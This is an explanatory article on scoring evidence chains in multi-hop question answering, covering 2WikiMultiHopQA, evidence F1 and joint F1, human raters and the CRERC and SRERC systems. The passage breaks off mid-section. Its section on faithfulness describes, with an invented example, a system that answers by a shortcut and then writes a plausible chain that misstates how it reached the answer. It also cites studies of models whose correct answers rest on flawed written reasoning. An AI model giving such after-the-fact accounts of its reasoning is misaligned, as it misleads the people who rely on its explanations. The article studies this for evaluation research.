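# Judging evidence chains in multi-hop question answering: automatic path scores and human raters

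## What is an evidence chain, and what could make it good or bad?

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system answers a question by combining two or more facts, usually from different documents. Along with the answer, the system can return an evidence chain (also called an evidence path or reasoning path), the ordered facts that make up its route from question to answer, so that a reader can check that route. Researchers judge these chains by comparing them automatically with a reference chain from a dataset or by asking people to rate them. For either method, they need some idea of what makes a chain good, and the field has several.

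*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the question of who was the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The question comes from the paper's dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, which supplies ten Wikipedia paragraphs with each question. In the paragraph on the 7th Earl, sentence 3 names his parents as John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, and Elizabeth Brownlow. In the paragraph on the 6th Earl, sentence 5 (numbering continues across paragraphs) names his parents as John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and Anne Cavendish. Answering the question requires both sentences. The 6th Earl connects them, and researchers call such a link a bridge entity.

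For this question the dataset stores three things, given here with the names in the chain shortened:

- **Answer:** John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter
- **Supporting facts:** sentences 3 and 5
- **Gold chain:** (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl), (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl)

Each bracket in the chain is a triple, one fact written as subject, relation, object. Researchers score a system's chain by comparing it with a reference called the gold chain. Supporting facts are the sentences in the supplied documents that are labeled in the dataset as needed for the answer.

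Supporting facts, the sentences that determine an answer, came first. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, write questions that needed both, and mark the supporting facts. Researchers still use the resulting dataset of 112,779 questions, also called HotpotQA. In its standard setting, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors.

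Marked sentences show where the facts are but not how they fit together. The two sentences about the Cecils together mention six people, including Elizabeth Brownlow's father, Sir John Brownlow, who is the 7th Earl's maternal grandfather rather than his paternal one. Highlighting both sentences doesn't show which family ties a system followed. Ho and colleagues added triples because picking supporting facts is a yes-or-no decision about each sentence, and they doubted that it could test reasoning at all.

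### Scoring a short answer

Two measures dominate the scoring of answers. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the gold answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words, as Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, describe them. F1 combines two fractions. Precision, P, is the share of the system's words that also occur in the gold answer. Recall, R, is the share of the gold answer's words that the system produced. F1 is their harmonic mean:

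F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system answers the Exeter question with just "John Cecil". The gold answer has six words, not counting the comma. Both of the system's words are among them, so P is 1 and R is 2/6. F1 is therefore 0.5, and exact match is 0.

Now suppose it answers "John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter", who is the 7th Earl's father. Five of the six words agree, so P and R are both 5/6 and F1 is 0.83. This wrong answer scores higher than an incomplete name for the right man. The case is extreme, since earls of one family share nearly all the words in their titles, but it shows that F1 measures only overlap. Researchers apply the same two measures to supporting facts and to chains, with whole sentences or triples in place of words.

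### Right answers by wrong routes

A system could also get the Exeter question right without working out anyone's parentage. Because the question asks for the 7th Earl's grandfather, it might just subtract two and answer "5th Earl". This works for this family but would fail for any family where the title had passed to a brother or a cousin. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the answer that skips some of the facts the question was meant to require.

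While building HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues found that some comparison questions could be answered from only one of the two articles. For example, a reader needs only the Iron Maiden article to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" Partly to address this, they added yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands are from the same country. They also set aside 18,089 questions, most of which needed only one paragraph, as an easy training set.

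A blunter test is to give multi-hop questions to a system that cannot combine paragraphs. Ho and colleagues did this with a single-hop version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It scored 64.6 F1 on HotpotQA and 55.9 on their own dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. They took the 8.7-point gap as a sign that many of their questions require several steps. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a multi-hop system they also ran dropped further, from 58.5 to 41.0, so answers in 2WikiMultiHopQA may have been harder to find. A score of 55.9 is also high for a system that reads one paragraph at a time. A single-hop model had averaged 86.7 F1 on the full pool of 192,606 questions, before Ho and colleagues sorted them by difficulty. They put the questions it solved, about four fifths of the pool, into the training data and drew the test questions from the rest.

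Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, gave BERT the full chain of passages instead of only the last one, where the answer appears, and F1 rose by just 1.3%. A reading method designed to match the passages against one another gained more from the same chains, so the earlier passages did hold useful information, but BERT made little use of it.

Those systems are old, but current models still have the problem. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max by deleting evidence. They first asked each question with all its paragraphs in place, then asked it again with the evidence for one step of the gold chain removed, repeating this for each step. In the Exeter case, that could mean deleting sentence 5 and checking whether the model still named the 5th Earl. As a control, they removed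 a similar amount of unrelated text. Their main measure, in the last column below, covers only the questions a model first got right. It is the share of deletions after which the model no longer gave the right answer, with every question counting equally. MuSiQue, in the third row, is a dataset built by chaining single-hop questions together and filtering out those that did not connect, to make shortcuts harder.

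| Dataset | Accuracy, all evidence | Accuracy, unrelated text removed | Accuracy, one step removed | Right answers lost with a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% | 27.4% |

On the first two datasets, then, about five in six correct answers survived the removal of a fact marked as necessary in the gold chain. Tao and colleagues give three possible explanations. The model may remember the answer from training, pick up a surface cue like the numbering of the earls, or find evidence elsewhere in the paragraphs that nobody had marked. In the third case, the reasoning may be sound. The test also doesn't show whether a model used the fact before it was removed, and a model that can answer without sentence 5 may well have used it when it was there. Tao and colleagues claim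 only that the answer survives deletion.

They also showed that the same models can follow a chain when they have to. They rebuilt the MuSiQue questions with invented names and added rival paths leading to wrong answers. The share of right answers that the models lost when a step was removed then rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. With every step present, the models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly.

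Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, looked for wrong routes in what models write down. They had people check 2,598 responses from three open models, each consisting of numbered reasoning steps (in effect, an evidence chain in sentences) and an answer. Of these, 2,114 gave the right answer. Their counts imply that at least 172 of the right answers followed a chain with an unsupported step. Another 28 followed a chain that pursued something other than the question or did not establish the answer given. In total, at least 9% of the right answers followed a written chain with one of these defects.

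*PRO-Step* (2026) reports a far higher rate for a system that retrieves its own documents, where 40.3% of right answers had a flawed intermediate step. A language model marked those steps under a different rubric, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, however, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) annotated responses from six models by hand and found that right answers came almost entirely from fully correct chains. One exception was DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, where its answers were correct much more often than its chains.

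### Four things "faithful" can mean

If a right answer can come with a bad chain, the chain needs to be judged separately. A good chain is usually called "faithful", but papers use the word in different senses. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026), which is about multi-hop questions, requires a faithful trace to be internally consistent and grounded in the evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own decision process. Chu and colleagues use both senses in a single paper. Their "faithfulness verifiers" are tools that check claims against documents, but they also use the "faithfulness" of a chain to mean whether it reflects how the model produced its answer.

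An invented case helps to pull the meanings apart. Imagine a system that answers the Exeter question correctly, "John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter", and returns this chain:

(7th Earl, child of, 6th Earl), (6th Earl, son of, 5th Earl)

Imagine too that it found the answer by counting down two from seven, and produced the chain afterwards.

**Matching the gold chain** means agreeing with the reference chain stored in the dataset. The invented chain has the right men in the right order, but neither of its triples uses the relation "father", which appears in both gold triples. If all three parts of a triple must agree, neither triple matches. "Father" is a relation label, the fixed name for that relation in Wikidata, the knowledge base behind the dataset and a structured companion to Wikipedia.

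A chain is **grounded** when the documents support every step in it. This chain is grounded because sentence 3 names the 6th Earl as a parent of the 7th, and sentence 5 describes the 6th Earl as a son of the 5th. Conversely, a chain can match the gold chain without being grounded, because a gold chain drawn from a knowledge base may include a fact that is missing from the supplied paragraphs.

Here, "grounded" means only that a step has support. The steps in a chain can all be grounded without answering the question, so that needs a separate check. For example, sentence 3 fully supports a chain from the 7th Earl to his mother, Elizabeth Brownlow, and on to her father, Sir John Brownlow, but this chain ends at the maternal grandfather, who is the wrong target. Chu and colleagues found 145 responses that failed even though every step had support. In some, the model pursued the wrong target,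 as in the Brownlow chain. In others, it stopped too early, or finished the reasoning and then submitted a different answer. One model was asked which of two films had the earlier-born director. It correctly worked out that Norman Jewison, director of *Moonstruck*, was born before Nicole Holofcener, but answered with Holofcener's film, *Please Give*.

**Plausible** means convincing to a human reader. Most people would accept the invented chain, which reads like a short family tree, but they might accept a false one as readily. If "4th Earl" replaced "5th Earl" at the end of the chain and in the answer, the paragraphs would no longer support the second step, but a reader who didn't have them would have little reason to object. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes a model's written reasoning as plausible in this sense, meaning that it convinces readers and presents a valid path to the solution,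 though the model may not have taken that path.

From here on, a chain is **faithful** if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The definition goes back to a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, and *State over Tokens* restates it in terms of the true causal process behind the model's output. The invented chain is unfaithful because the system got its answer from the numbers in the titles, while the chain mentions only parents and sons. If the system had returned "seven minus two is five" instead, that chain would have been faithful but worthless as evidence about anyone's grandfather. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions. We know how the invented system got its answer only because the example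 stipulates it. If a second system traced the descent father by father and returned the same two triples, its chain would be faithful.

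## How are gold chains made from a knowledge base, and how are predictions scored against them?

A computer program produced the Exeter question, its answer, and its gold chain. Ho and colleagues generated all 192,606 questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA, and their gold chains, automatically from Wikidata and Wikipedia. People wrote the question templates and checked the rules for combining facts.

Wikidata describes an entity through statements, each pairing a relation with a value. The entry for the 7th Earl, for example, pairs "father" with the 6th Earl, which gives the first triple in the gold chain. Entries also link to Wikipedia articles, and an article's opening summary supplies a paragraph of text about the same entity. The program starts with triples and builds a question around them, so the gold chain exists before the question.

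This method also keeps the wording uniform. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found 32 relation labels in the dataset's training chains. The paper also used R4C, a dataset in which crowd workers wrote triples for HotpotQA questions in something close to ordinary English. R4C had 4,791 relations, many of which meant the same thing, such as "is in" and "is located in". A short fixed list makes chains easy to compare by machine, as long as the system under test uses the same list.

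### From triples to questions

The dataset has four types of question:

| Type | Questions | Example | Gold chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Who founded the company that distributed the film *La La Land*? | (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment), (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger) |
| Comparison | 57,989 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | (Albert Einstein, date of birth, 14 March 1879), (Abraham Lincoln, date of birth, February 12, 1809) |
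| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Of the films *The Woman Next Door* and *La estatua de carne*, which had the older director? | Four triples: the director of each film and the date of birth of each director |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter? | (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl), (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl) |

Inference and compositional questions both follow two triples in a row. The difference is that English has a single term for the combined relation in an inference question. Ho and colleagues wrote these combinations as logical rules, for example:

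spouse(a, b) ∧ mother(b, c) ⇒ mother-in-law(a, c)

If b is the spouse of a, and c is the mother of b, then c is the mother-in-law of a. They started from the output of AMIE, a program that finds such regularities in knowledge bases, checked the candidates by hand, and kept 28 rules that suited Wikidata's relations. The rules produce short, natural questions that still need two facts to answer. As a result, a question might not contain the relations in its gold chain. For example, the Exeter question contains the word "grandfather", but both gold triples contain "father".

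To write templates for comparison questions, Ho and colleagues replaced the names in the 17,456 comparison questions in HotpotQA's training set with entity types and used the resulting patterns as a guide. They extended these templates to cover bridge-comparison questions and wrote the templates for the other two question types by hand.

With the templates and rules in place, the program could build the Exeter question as follows:

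1. Pick an entity, the 7th Earl, and find a Wikidata statement with a relation from a predefined list. This gives (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl).
2. Do the same for the 6th Earl, which gives (6th Earl, father, 5th Earl).
3. Fetch the Wikipedia paragraphs on the 7th and 6th Earls and check the names in them. The first paragraph must mention the 6th Earl but not the 5th. The second must mention the 5th Earl but not the 7th.
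4. Apply the rule that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, and put the 7th Earl's name into the matching template.
5. Store the 5th Earl as the answer and the two triples as the gold chain, together with the supporting facts.

The conditions in step 3 are meant to make the question multi-hop by ensuring that the first paragraph doesn't contain the answer and the second doesn't mention the person in the question. For a comparison question, the program instead picks two entities of the same kind and a relation that both have, such as date of birth, then checks that each entity's paragraph contains its value for that relation. Ho and colleagues discarded questions with more than one true answer and added distractor paragraphs to bring each set to ten.

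For comparison questions, the gold chain leaves out the final comparison. If a question asks which of two people was born first, the chain has a triple for each birth date but none for comparing the dates. In 2023 Ho and colleagues acknowledged that such chains do not describe the full path from question to answer.

### A name in the right paragraph

The check in step 3 covers names but not relations. It confirms that the 6th Earl's name appears in the paragraph on the 7th Earl, but it would also pass if that paragraph described the 6th Earl as a neighbor.

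Ho and colleagues give the example of Rakel Dink, whose spouse in Wikidata is Hrant Dink. The Wikipedia paragraph describes her as a Turkish Armenian human rights activist and head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. The triple passes because the paragraph contains her husband's name, but the name appears only as part of the foundation's name. A reader might guess from the shared surname that the two were related, but couldn't tell whether Hrant was her husband, brother or father.

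Ho and colleagues examined 100 samples and found 8 in which the Wikipedia text did not match the Wikidata triple. If those 100 were chosen at random, the true rate is plausibly between about 4% and 15%. At 8%, the full dataset would contain about 15,000 such questions.

In these cases the paragraphs do not fully support the gold chain. A system that reports only what the paragraphs support will miss the marriage and lose credit. A system that learned about the marriage in training can still match the gold triple, so its higher score reflects better recall of Wikidata rather than better reading.

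### Evidence F1 and joint F1

Evidence F1 applies the F1 formula to whole triples. Suppose a system returns m triples, the gold chain has n, and k of them match. Then:

- Evidence precision: P_evi = k / m
- Evidence recall: R_evi = k / n
- Evidence F1 = 2k / (m + n)

According to Alab-NII's official repository for *2WikiMultihopQA*, the dataset's scoring script is adapted from HotpotQA's. The HotpotQA script, *hotpot_evaluate_v1.py*, treats supporting facts as pairs of an article title and a sentence number. A predicted pair counts only if both parts match a gold pair, and the order of the pairs doesn't matter. Under the same rule for triples, the subject, relation and object would all have to match, and a triple with only two correct parts would get no credit. A shuffled chain would also score as well as an ordered one, so the score would not measure the order that the term "evidence chain"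 implies.

To judge a system as a whole, Ho and colleagues multiply the precision values for the answer, the supporting facts and the evidence, and do the same for recall:

P_joint = P_ans × P_sup × P_evi

R_joint = R_ans × R_sup × R_evi

Joint F1 = 2 × P_joint × R_joint / (P_joint + R_joint)

If P_joint and R_joint are both zero, joint F1 is zero by convention. Joint exact match is 1 if the answer, supporting facts and evidence are all exactly right, and 0 otherwise.

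Suppose a system gives the right answer to the Exeter question, picks the right two sentences, and returns this chain:

(7th Earl, father, 6th Earl), (6th Earl, son of, 5th Earl)

The first triple matches the gold chain. The second has the right people but the wrong relation label, so it does not match. Precision and recall are both 1 for the answer and for the supporting facts, and both 1/2 for the evidence. P_joint and R_joint are therefore both 1 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so joint F1 is also 0.5.

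Suppose the system also writes "child of" instead of "father" in the first triple, which gives the grounded chain from the earlier example. Neither triple now matches the gold chain, so evidence precision, evidence recall and joint F1 all fall to 0. A system that named the wrong man, picked two irrelevant sentences and returned nonsense triples would also get a joint F1 of 0.

An unexpected name can lower the score as much as an unexpected relation, depending on where it occurs. The 5th Earl appears in only one gold triple, so a different name for him there would halve the evidence score. The 6th Earl is the bridge entity and appears in both triples, so if the system used a name for him that differed from the one in the gold chain, both triples would fail and joint F1 would be 0.

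Extra triples also lower the score, even when they are true. If a system gave both birth dates as evidence for the Einstein question and then added (Abraham Lincoln, born before, Albert Einstein), its evidence precision would be 2/3 and its evidence F1 0.8, because the added triple completes the argument but is not in the gold chain. With the two dates alone, both scores would be 1.

### How people did on the same task

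Ho and colleagues also had three graduate students work on each of 100 random questions from the test set. The students received the question, the paragraphs and a list of allowed relations, and supplied an answer, supporting facts and a set of triples. The columns headed "best of three" use only the highest of the three students' scores on each question, to estimate the upper bound for human performance.

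| Task | Average exact match | Average F1 | Best of three, exact match | Best of three, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 80.67 | 82.34 | 91.00 | 91.79 |
| Supporting facts | 85.33 | 92.63 | 88.00 | 93.75 |
| Evidence | 57.67 | 75.63 | 64.00 | 78.81 |
| Joint | 53.00 | 66.69 | 62.00 | 75.25 |

The three students were much better at finding the right sentences than at reproducing the gold triples. Their average exact match was 57.67, meaning that 173 of their 300 chains exactly matched the gold chain. Their best-of-three score was 64, so on 36 of the 100 questions none of them produced the gold chain.

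If the three students' misses had been independent, at least one student would have matched the gold chain on about 92% of questions. Instead, the students repeatedly missed on the same questions. Some of those questions may have been harder, or the gold chain may have been in a form that no reader of the paragraphs would choose.

Ho and colleagues offer an explanation of this second kind. They suggest that people scored low on evidence because one entity can have several names. This is a conjecture, but it fits the pattern. Three students who read the same paragraph will tend to copy the same name from it, and if Wikidata has a different one, all three will miss. The wording of relations is a less likely cause because the students had the list, although they could still have picked the wrong label. Cases like Rakel Dink's, at 8 in 100, would cover less than a quarter of the 36 questions,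 so they can't explain most of the misses.

The test is therefore a poor measure of how well people reason through two steps, because the students had to guess how a database had recorded a fact, and a chain that a careful reader would accept could still count as an error.

### Aliases for entities

On December 8, 2020, Alab-NII released an update to handle entities with more than one name. It added Wikidata identifiers, which stay the same whatever an entity is called, to the gold answers and gold triples. It also added a file of aliases and a new scoring script that uses them. For example, if the gold object is "United States" and the file lists "USA" as an alias, the script can accept either.

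The update covers all inference and compositional questions, but only those comparison and bridge-comparison questions that involve a country, country of origin or country of citizenship. Many of the others depend on dates, which have no aliases of this kind.

The update does not appear to accept alternative names for relations. Alab-NII gives the multiple names of entities as the reason for the change and mentions no alternative relation labels. Published scores suggest that the labels still matter a great deal. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built two versions of one system in *Decomposing Complex Questions Makes Multi-Hop QA Easier and More Interpretable*. CRERC, which picks relations from the dataset's labels, had an evidence F1 of 70.32, while SRERC, which copies relation words from the question, had 25.67. So a chain with "6th Earl" under another name may now match, but the chain with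 "child of" and "son of" would presumably still score zero.

The human scores above come from the original paper, which predates the update. Alab-NII posted revised versions of the paper's result tables, but Fu and colleagues still used the original human scores in 2021 when they described their system as close to human performance. If they scored the system with the new script, it benefited from aliases that were not used in scoring the students.

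### The leaderboard

The test answers are not public, so researchers who want an official score have to contact the dataset's maintainers with their predictions. Alab-NII lists ten entries on its leaderboard, dated from October 2020 to August 2023. Eight have evidence scores. Four of the ten show how the results developed:

| Entry | Date | Answer F1 | Supporting facts F1 | Evidence exact match | Evidence F1 | Joint F1 |
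|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | October 2020 | 43.93 | 65.26 | 1.07 | 14.94 | 5.41 |
| NA-Reviewer | October 2021 | 81.91 | 94.31 | 53.66 | 70.83 | 65.23 |
| BigBird-base | June 2022 | 79.68 | 92.13 | 45.75 | 76.64 | 63.24 |
| Beam Retrieval | August 2023 | 90.87 | 98.15 | none | none | none |

The two middle entries rank differently depending on the evidence measure. NA-Reviewer, a successor to CRERC, produced more chains that matched completely, but BigBird-base had the higher evidence F1. This may be because NA-Reviewer answers one sub-question at a time and uses each answer in the next, so a mistake about the bridge entity makes both triples wrong. BigBird-base, which Ho and colleagues trained for their 2023 paper, predicts relations between pairs of entities from the text, so it can get partial credit for one correct triple when another is wrong.

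BigBird-base also ignores the order of the triples, which Ho and colleagues list as a limitation. It still has the highest evidence F1 on the leaderboard, slightly above the students' average of 75.63. This is only weak evidence that its chains are better than human ones, because the students answered just 100 questions and may have faced stricter scoring. The students also scored about 12 points higher than the model on exact match.

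The joint scores show how closely each system's chain and answer go together. NA-Reviewer's joint exact match was 52.75, less than a point below its evidence exact match, so when its chain fully matched the gold chain, its answer and supporting facts were almost always right too. BigBird-base's joint exact match was 39.30, so about one in seven of its fully matching chains came with a wrong answer or the wrong supporting facts. A model that predicts triples and answers side by side can get the triples right but the answer wrong.

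The newest system in the table, Beam Retrieval, has by far the best answers but produces no chain of triples. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces the system, which selects a sequence of relevant passages and passes them to a second model that extracts the answer and the supporting facts. On this dataset, it selected exactly the right set of passages for 99.93% of the development questions. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not use the triples in training or evaluation, so the system's entry in the table has gaps. Its answer F1 of 90.87 therefore doesn't show whether it could have explained its answers in triples.

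Researchers have also recently used 2WikiMultiHopQA without scoring triples. *QueryFlow* (2026) evaluates a retrieval system on 1,000 of the dataset's questions by measuring whether the system finds the documents that contain the supporting facts. For the Exeter question, a system would get full credit for finding the paragraphs on the 7th and 6th Earls, even if it then followed the mother's line. In their deletion tests, Tao and colleagues used the gold chain to choose what to delete and then scored the answers. Two papers are too few to show that researchers have stopped using evidence F1, but no leaderboard entry has included it since June 2022.

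Scoring by triples is still used where systems query a knowledge base directly. *Clearing the FoG* (2026) tests agents that look up facts in Wikidata, on other question sets. Its evidence coverage score is the share of gold triples that an agent's queries return, averaged over all questions. In the notation above, this is evidence recall, k / n, so irrelevant extra triples do not lower it. The agent gets its triples from the same knowledge base as the gold ones, so it does not have to guess that Wikidata's term for nationality is "country of citizenship".

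## Why can a model answer well and still score badly on its chain?

Fu and colleagues built CRERC and SRERC mostly from the same parts. The two versions answer questions almost equally well, but their evidence F1 scores differ by nearly 45 points, almost entirely because the relations in their triples are worded differently.

### A system in three modules

The system consists of a Relation Extractor, a Reader and a Comparator, which Fu and colleagues trained separately. One of their printed examples uses all three. The question is which film has the older director, *The Woman Next Door* or *La estatua de carne*, and CRERC handles it as follows:

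1. The Relation Extractor receives only the question. It classifies it as a bridge-comparison question, marks the two film titles as subjects, and picks the relations "director" and "date of birth".
2. The system joins one film to the first relation, which gives the sub-question "La estatua de carne, director". The Reader searches the paragraphs and returns Chano Urueta.
3. Urueta becomes the subject of the next sub-question, "Chano Urueta, date of birth", and the Reader returns February 24, 1904.
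4. The same two lookups for the other film return François Truffaut and 6 February 1932.
5. The Comparator receives the question and the two dates. It chooses among four outcomes (equal, not equal, first option, last option) and so settles on *La estatua de carne*.

Compositional and inference questions don't need the Comparator, because the Reader's last answer is the final answer.

The chain is a by-product of these lookups. Each sub-question already has a subject and a relation, and the Reader's answer supplies the object, so four lookups leave four triples. The relation tells the Reader what to look for and also becomes the middle part of the triple, where the scoring script compares it with a Wikidata label. A phrase can therefore lead the Reader to the right answer without matching the label.

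One version, CRERC, uses a classifier to choose the relation from 35 labels that Fu and colleagues collected from the dataset's gold chains. The other, SRERC, copies the relation from the question using a pointer network, which marks where a span of text starts and ends. For the two films, it copied "director" and "older". The gold chains don't show which words of a question express a relation, so Fu and colleagues used crowdsourcing to build 1,000 training samples with those words marked.

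CRERC can only handle relations on its list, which Fu and colleagues concede makes it much less versatile. SRERC can copy any phrase from a question but can't produce other words.

In both versions, the Reader is an ALBERT model, a relative of BERT. It can read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and the ten paragraphs together are usually longer than that, so a filter selects paragraphs first. The filter finds the paragraphs that mention names in the question, picks up other names from the relevant sentences, and repeats the search with those. For example, the paragraph on a film leads to the paragraph on its director.

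### Less than a point apart on answers

Fu and colleagues compared the two versions on the 12,576 questions of the development set, the part of the dataset whose answers are public:

| Measure | CRERC | SRERC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer exact match | 71.56 | 69.74 | 1.82 |
| Answer F1 | 74.51 | 73.81 | 0.70 |
| Supporting facts F1 | 92.75 | 89.95 | 2.80 |
| Evidence exact match | 55.88 | 8.26 | 47.62 |
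| Evidence F1 | 70.32 | 25.67 | 44.65 |
| Joint F1 | 60.21 | 21.80 | 38.41 |

The low evidence score also lowers the joint score, so CRERC's joint F1 is almost three times that of a system that gives nearly the same answers from nearly the same sentences.

SRERC's evidence F1 of 25.67 looks odd beside the scores of two other systems in the paper. Fu and colleagues added the triple-producing component of the dataset's baseline system to an older model called QFE. This combination got only 38.30% of answers exactly right, against SRERC's 69.74%, but its evidence F1 was 33.68, eight points higher than SRERC's. They also ran CRERC without its paragraph filter. The Reader then often failed to find the information it needed, and answer F1 dropped to 38.79 and evidence F1 to 16.72. SRERC's evidence F1 is much closer to that of CRERC without the filter than to that of the full CRERC.

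The scores for the separate modules don't come close to explaining the gap of 44.65 points. In both versions, the Relation Extractor identified the question type essentially every time and got the subject exactly right for 86.0% of questions, and the Comparator was right 97.6% of the time. The Reader did slightly worse in SRERC, with an exact match of 91.6% against 94.0%, perhaps because a cue like "older" is harder to follow than "date of birth".

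SRERC also rarely copied the wrong words, as its extracted relations matched the reference spans 99.7% of the time. Fu and colleagues do not say whether those references came from the same crowdsourcing as the training samples. If they did, SRERC was copying almost exactly what people had marked. It learned its task well, but evidence F1 measures a different task.

### Points that CRERC loses too

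CRERC chose the right relation labels for 99.9% of questions and still fell about 30 points short of a full evidence score. Nearly all of those points must have gone on names and values. Its results by question type show where:

| Question type | Answer exact match | Evidence exact match | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 72.96 | 87.80 | 93.68 |
| Bridge-comparison | 92.11 | 71.07 | 90.41 |
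| Compositional | 63.88 | 36.17 | 53.38 |
| Inference | 58.30 | 32.92 | 46.03 |

On compositional questions, CRERC got 63.88% of the answers exactly right but only 36.17% of the chains. At least 27.7% of these questions therefore had a right answer but a chain that did not fully match. In some of them, the Reader may have found the right bridge entity under a name that Wikidata doesn't use. In others, the Relation Extractor may have cut off part of the subject's name, which would make the first triple wrong without stopping the Reader from finding the right paragraph.

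A model can also answer a bridge-comparison question correctly with a wrong value in its chain, because the answer depends only on which of two values is larger. At least 21% of these questions had a right answer without a fully matching chain. In this example, Truffaut was born in 1932, so the system would pick the right film even if it had Urueta's birth date wrong by twenty years. A chain with the wrong date should still lose credit.

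Comparison questions show the reverse pattern. CRERC's chain fully matched the gold chain on 87.80% of them, but its answer was right on only 72.96%, so at least 14.8% had a perfect chain and a wrong answer. The Comparator was 97.6% accurate overall, so its errors don't explain most of these cases. The gold chain stops at the two values being compared, so a mistake in comparing them doesn't lower evidence F1.

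SRERC shares the modules that cause most of these losses. It loses a further 44.65 points because of the relations, and Fu and colleagues give examples of these.

### Eight printed outputs

The paper's appendix has eight questions, two of each type, with the chains from both versions. Fu and colleagues do not say how they chose them. They give the gold answers but not the gold chains, so readers have to infer the chains from the relation labels and rules that Ho and colleagues list for each question type. The inference is fairly safe because the chain for a paternal grandfather, for example, can only be "father" followed by "father".

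The scores below are based on those inferred chains and on the assumption that the scoring script ignores capitalization and stray punctuation in triples, as HotpotQA's script does in answers.

| Question | Inferred gold relations | SRERC's relations | CRERC's evidence F1 | SRERC's evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Kévin Ledanois's father born? | father, place of birth | father, place of birth | 1 | 1 |
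| What nationality is the director of *Top Floor Girl*? | director, country of citizenship | director, nationality | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Which came out earlier, *Aram + Aram = Kinnaram* or *Thayagam*? | publication date (both films) | came out (both films) | 1 | 0 |
| Who is younger, Osita Chidoka or David Faurschou? | date of birth (both men) | younger (both men) | 1 | 0 |
| Who is Kerry Earnhardt's paternal grandfather? | father, father | grandfather, grandfather | 1 | 0 |
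| Who is Alice Claypoole Vanderbilt's mother-in-law? | spouse, mother | no word, mother | 1 | 0.5 |
| Which has the older director, *The Woman Next Door* or *La estatua de carne*? | director, date of birth (both films) | director, older (both films) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Whose director died later, *Fugitives for a Night* or *Chinese in Paris*? | director, date of death (both films) | director, die (both films) | 1 | 0.44 |

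The two versions found the same people, places and dates in all eight cases. Any differences in their scores come from the relations, apart from one extra triple in the last case.

In the first two cases the scores don't differ. For Kévin Ledanois's father, both versions returned "Montreuil-sous-Bois" where the gold answer is "Montreuil", another name for the same town. The score of 1 holds only if the dataset's alias file links the two names; otherwise both versions would get 0.5. For *Top Floor Girl*, both versions described the director, Max Varnel, as "French-born", while the gold answer is "French". "French-born" doesn't quite answer the question, because a person born in France can have another nationality. The second triple would have failed on this object anyway, so writing "nationality" instead of "country of citizenship" didn't lower SRERC's score.

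Apart from the extra triple, SRERC's eight chains contain 20 triples, one for each in the gold chains. Eight have the gold label because the question happens to contain it. The other 12 fall into four groups, which the score does not distinguish between.

#### Harmless rewording

Five of the 12 mean the same as the gold label but use different words: "nationality" for Max Varnel, "came out" for the two Indian films, and "die" for the two directors. "Leslie Goodwins, die, 8 January 1969" is clumsy, but its meaning is clear. The dataset's question uses "nationality" for the relation "country of citizenship", so a metric that treats the two as different penalizes a system for using the question's vocabulary.

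The clearest unfair score of the eight is SRERC's 0 for *Thayagam* and *Aram + Aram = Kinnaram*. SRERC gave the right years, 1996 and 1985, and the right answer, but it scored 0 because neither of its triples has the words "publication date".

The chain for *Fugitives for a Night* has a further problem. After the four expected triples, SRERC added a fifth:

(8 January 1969, less than, 23 May 2003)

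This is the only triple in the 16 printed chains that states a comparison. It is true, but it lowers the score. The predicted chain has five triples and the gold chain has four, and two match, so evidence F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. Without the extra triple, it would be 4/8, or 0.5.

More recent systems also choose their own wording. *π-CoT* (2025) describes a method that turns a question into a query in Prolog, a logic programming language, and answers the parts in turn. One of its queries uses the relation "birthplace" to look up where John Phan was born. If the gold chain used Wikidata's "place of birth", that triple would fail just as "came out" does. The same query has a "region" relation that links three things (a country, a place in it, and the region to be found), so it does not fit into a triple, which links only two.

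#### Misleading labels

Four of the 12 pair a date with a word that doesn't describe it. In answer to the question about Chidoka and Faurschou, SRERC returned:

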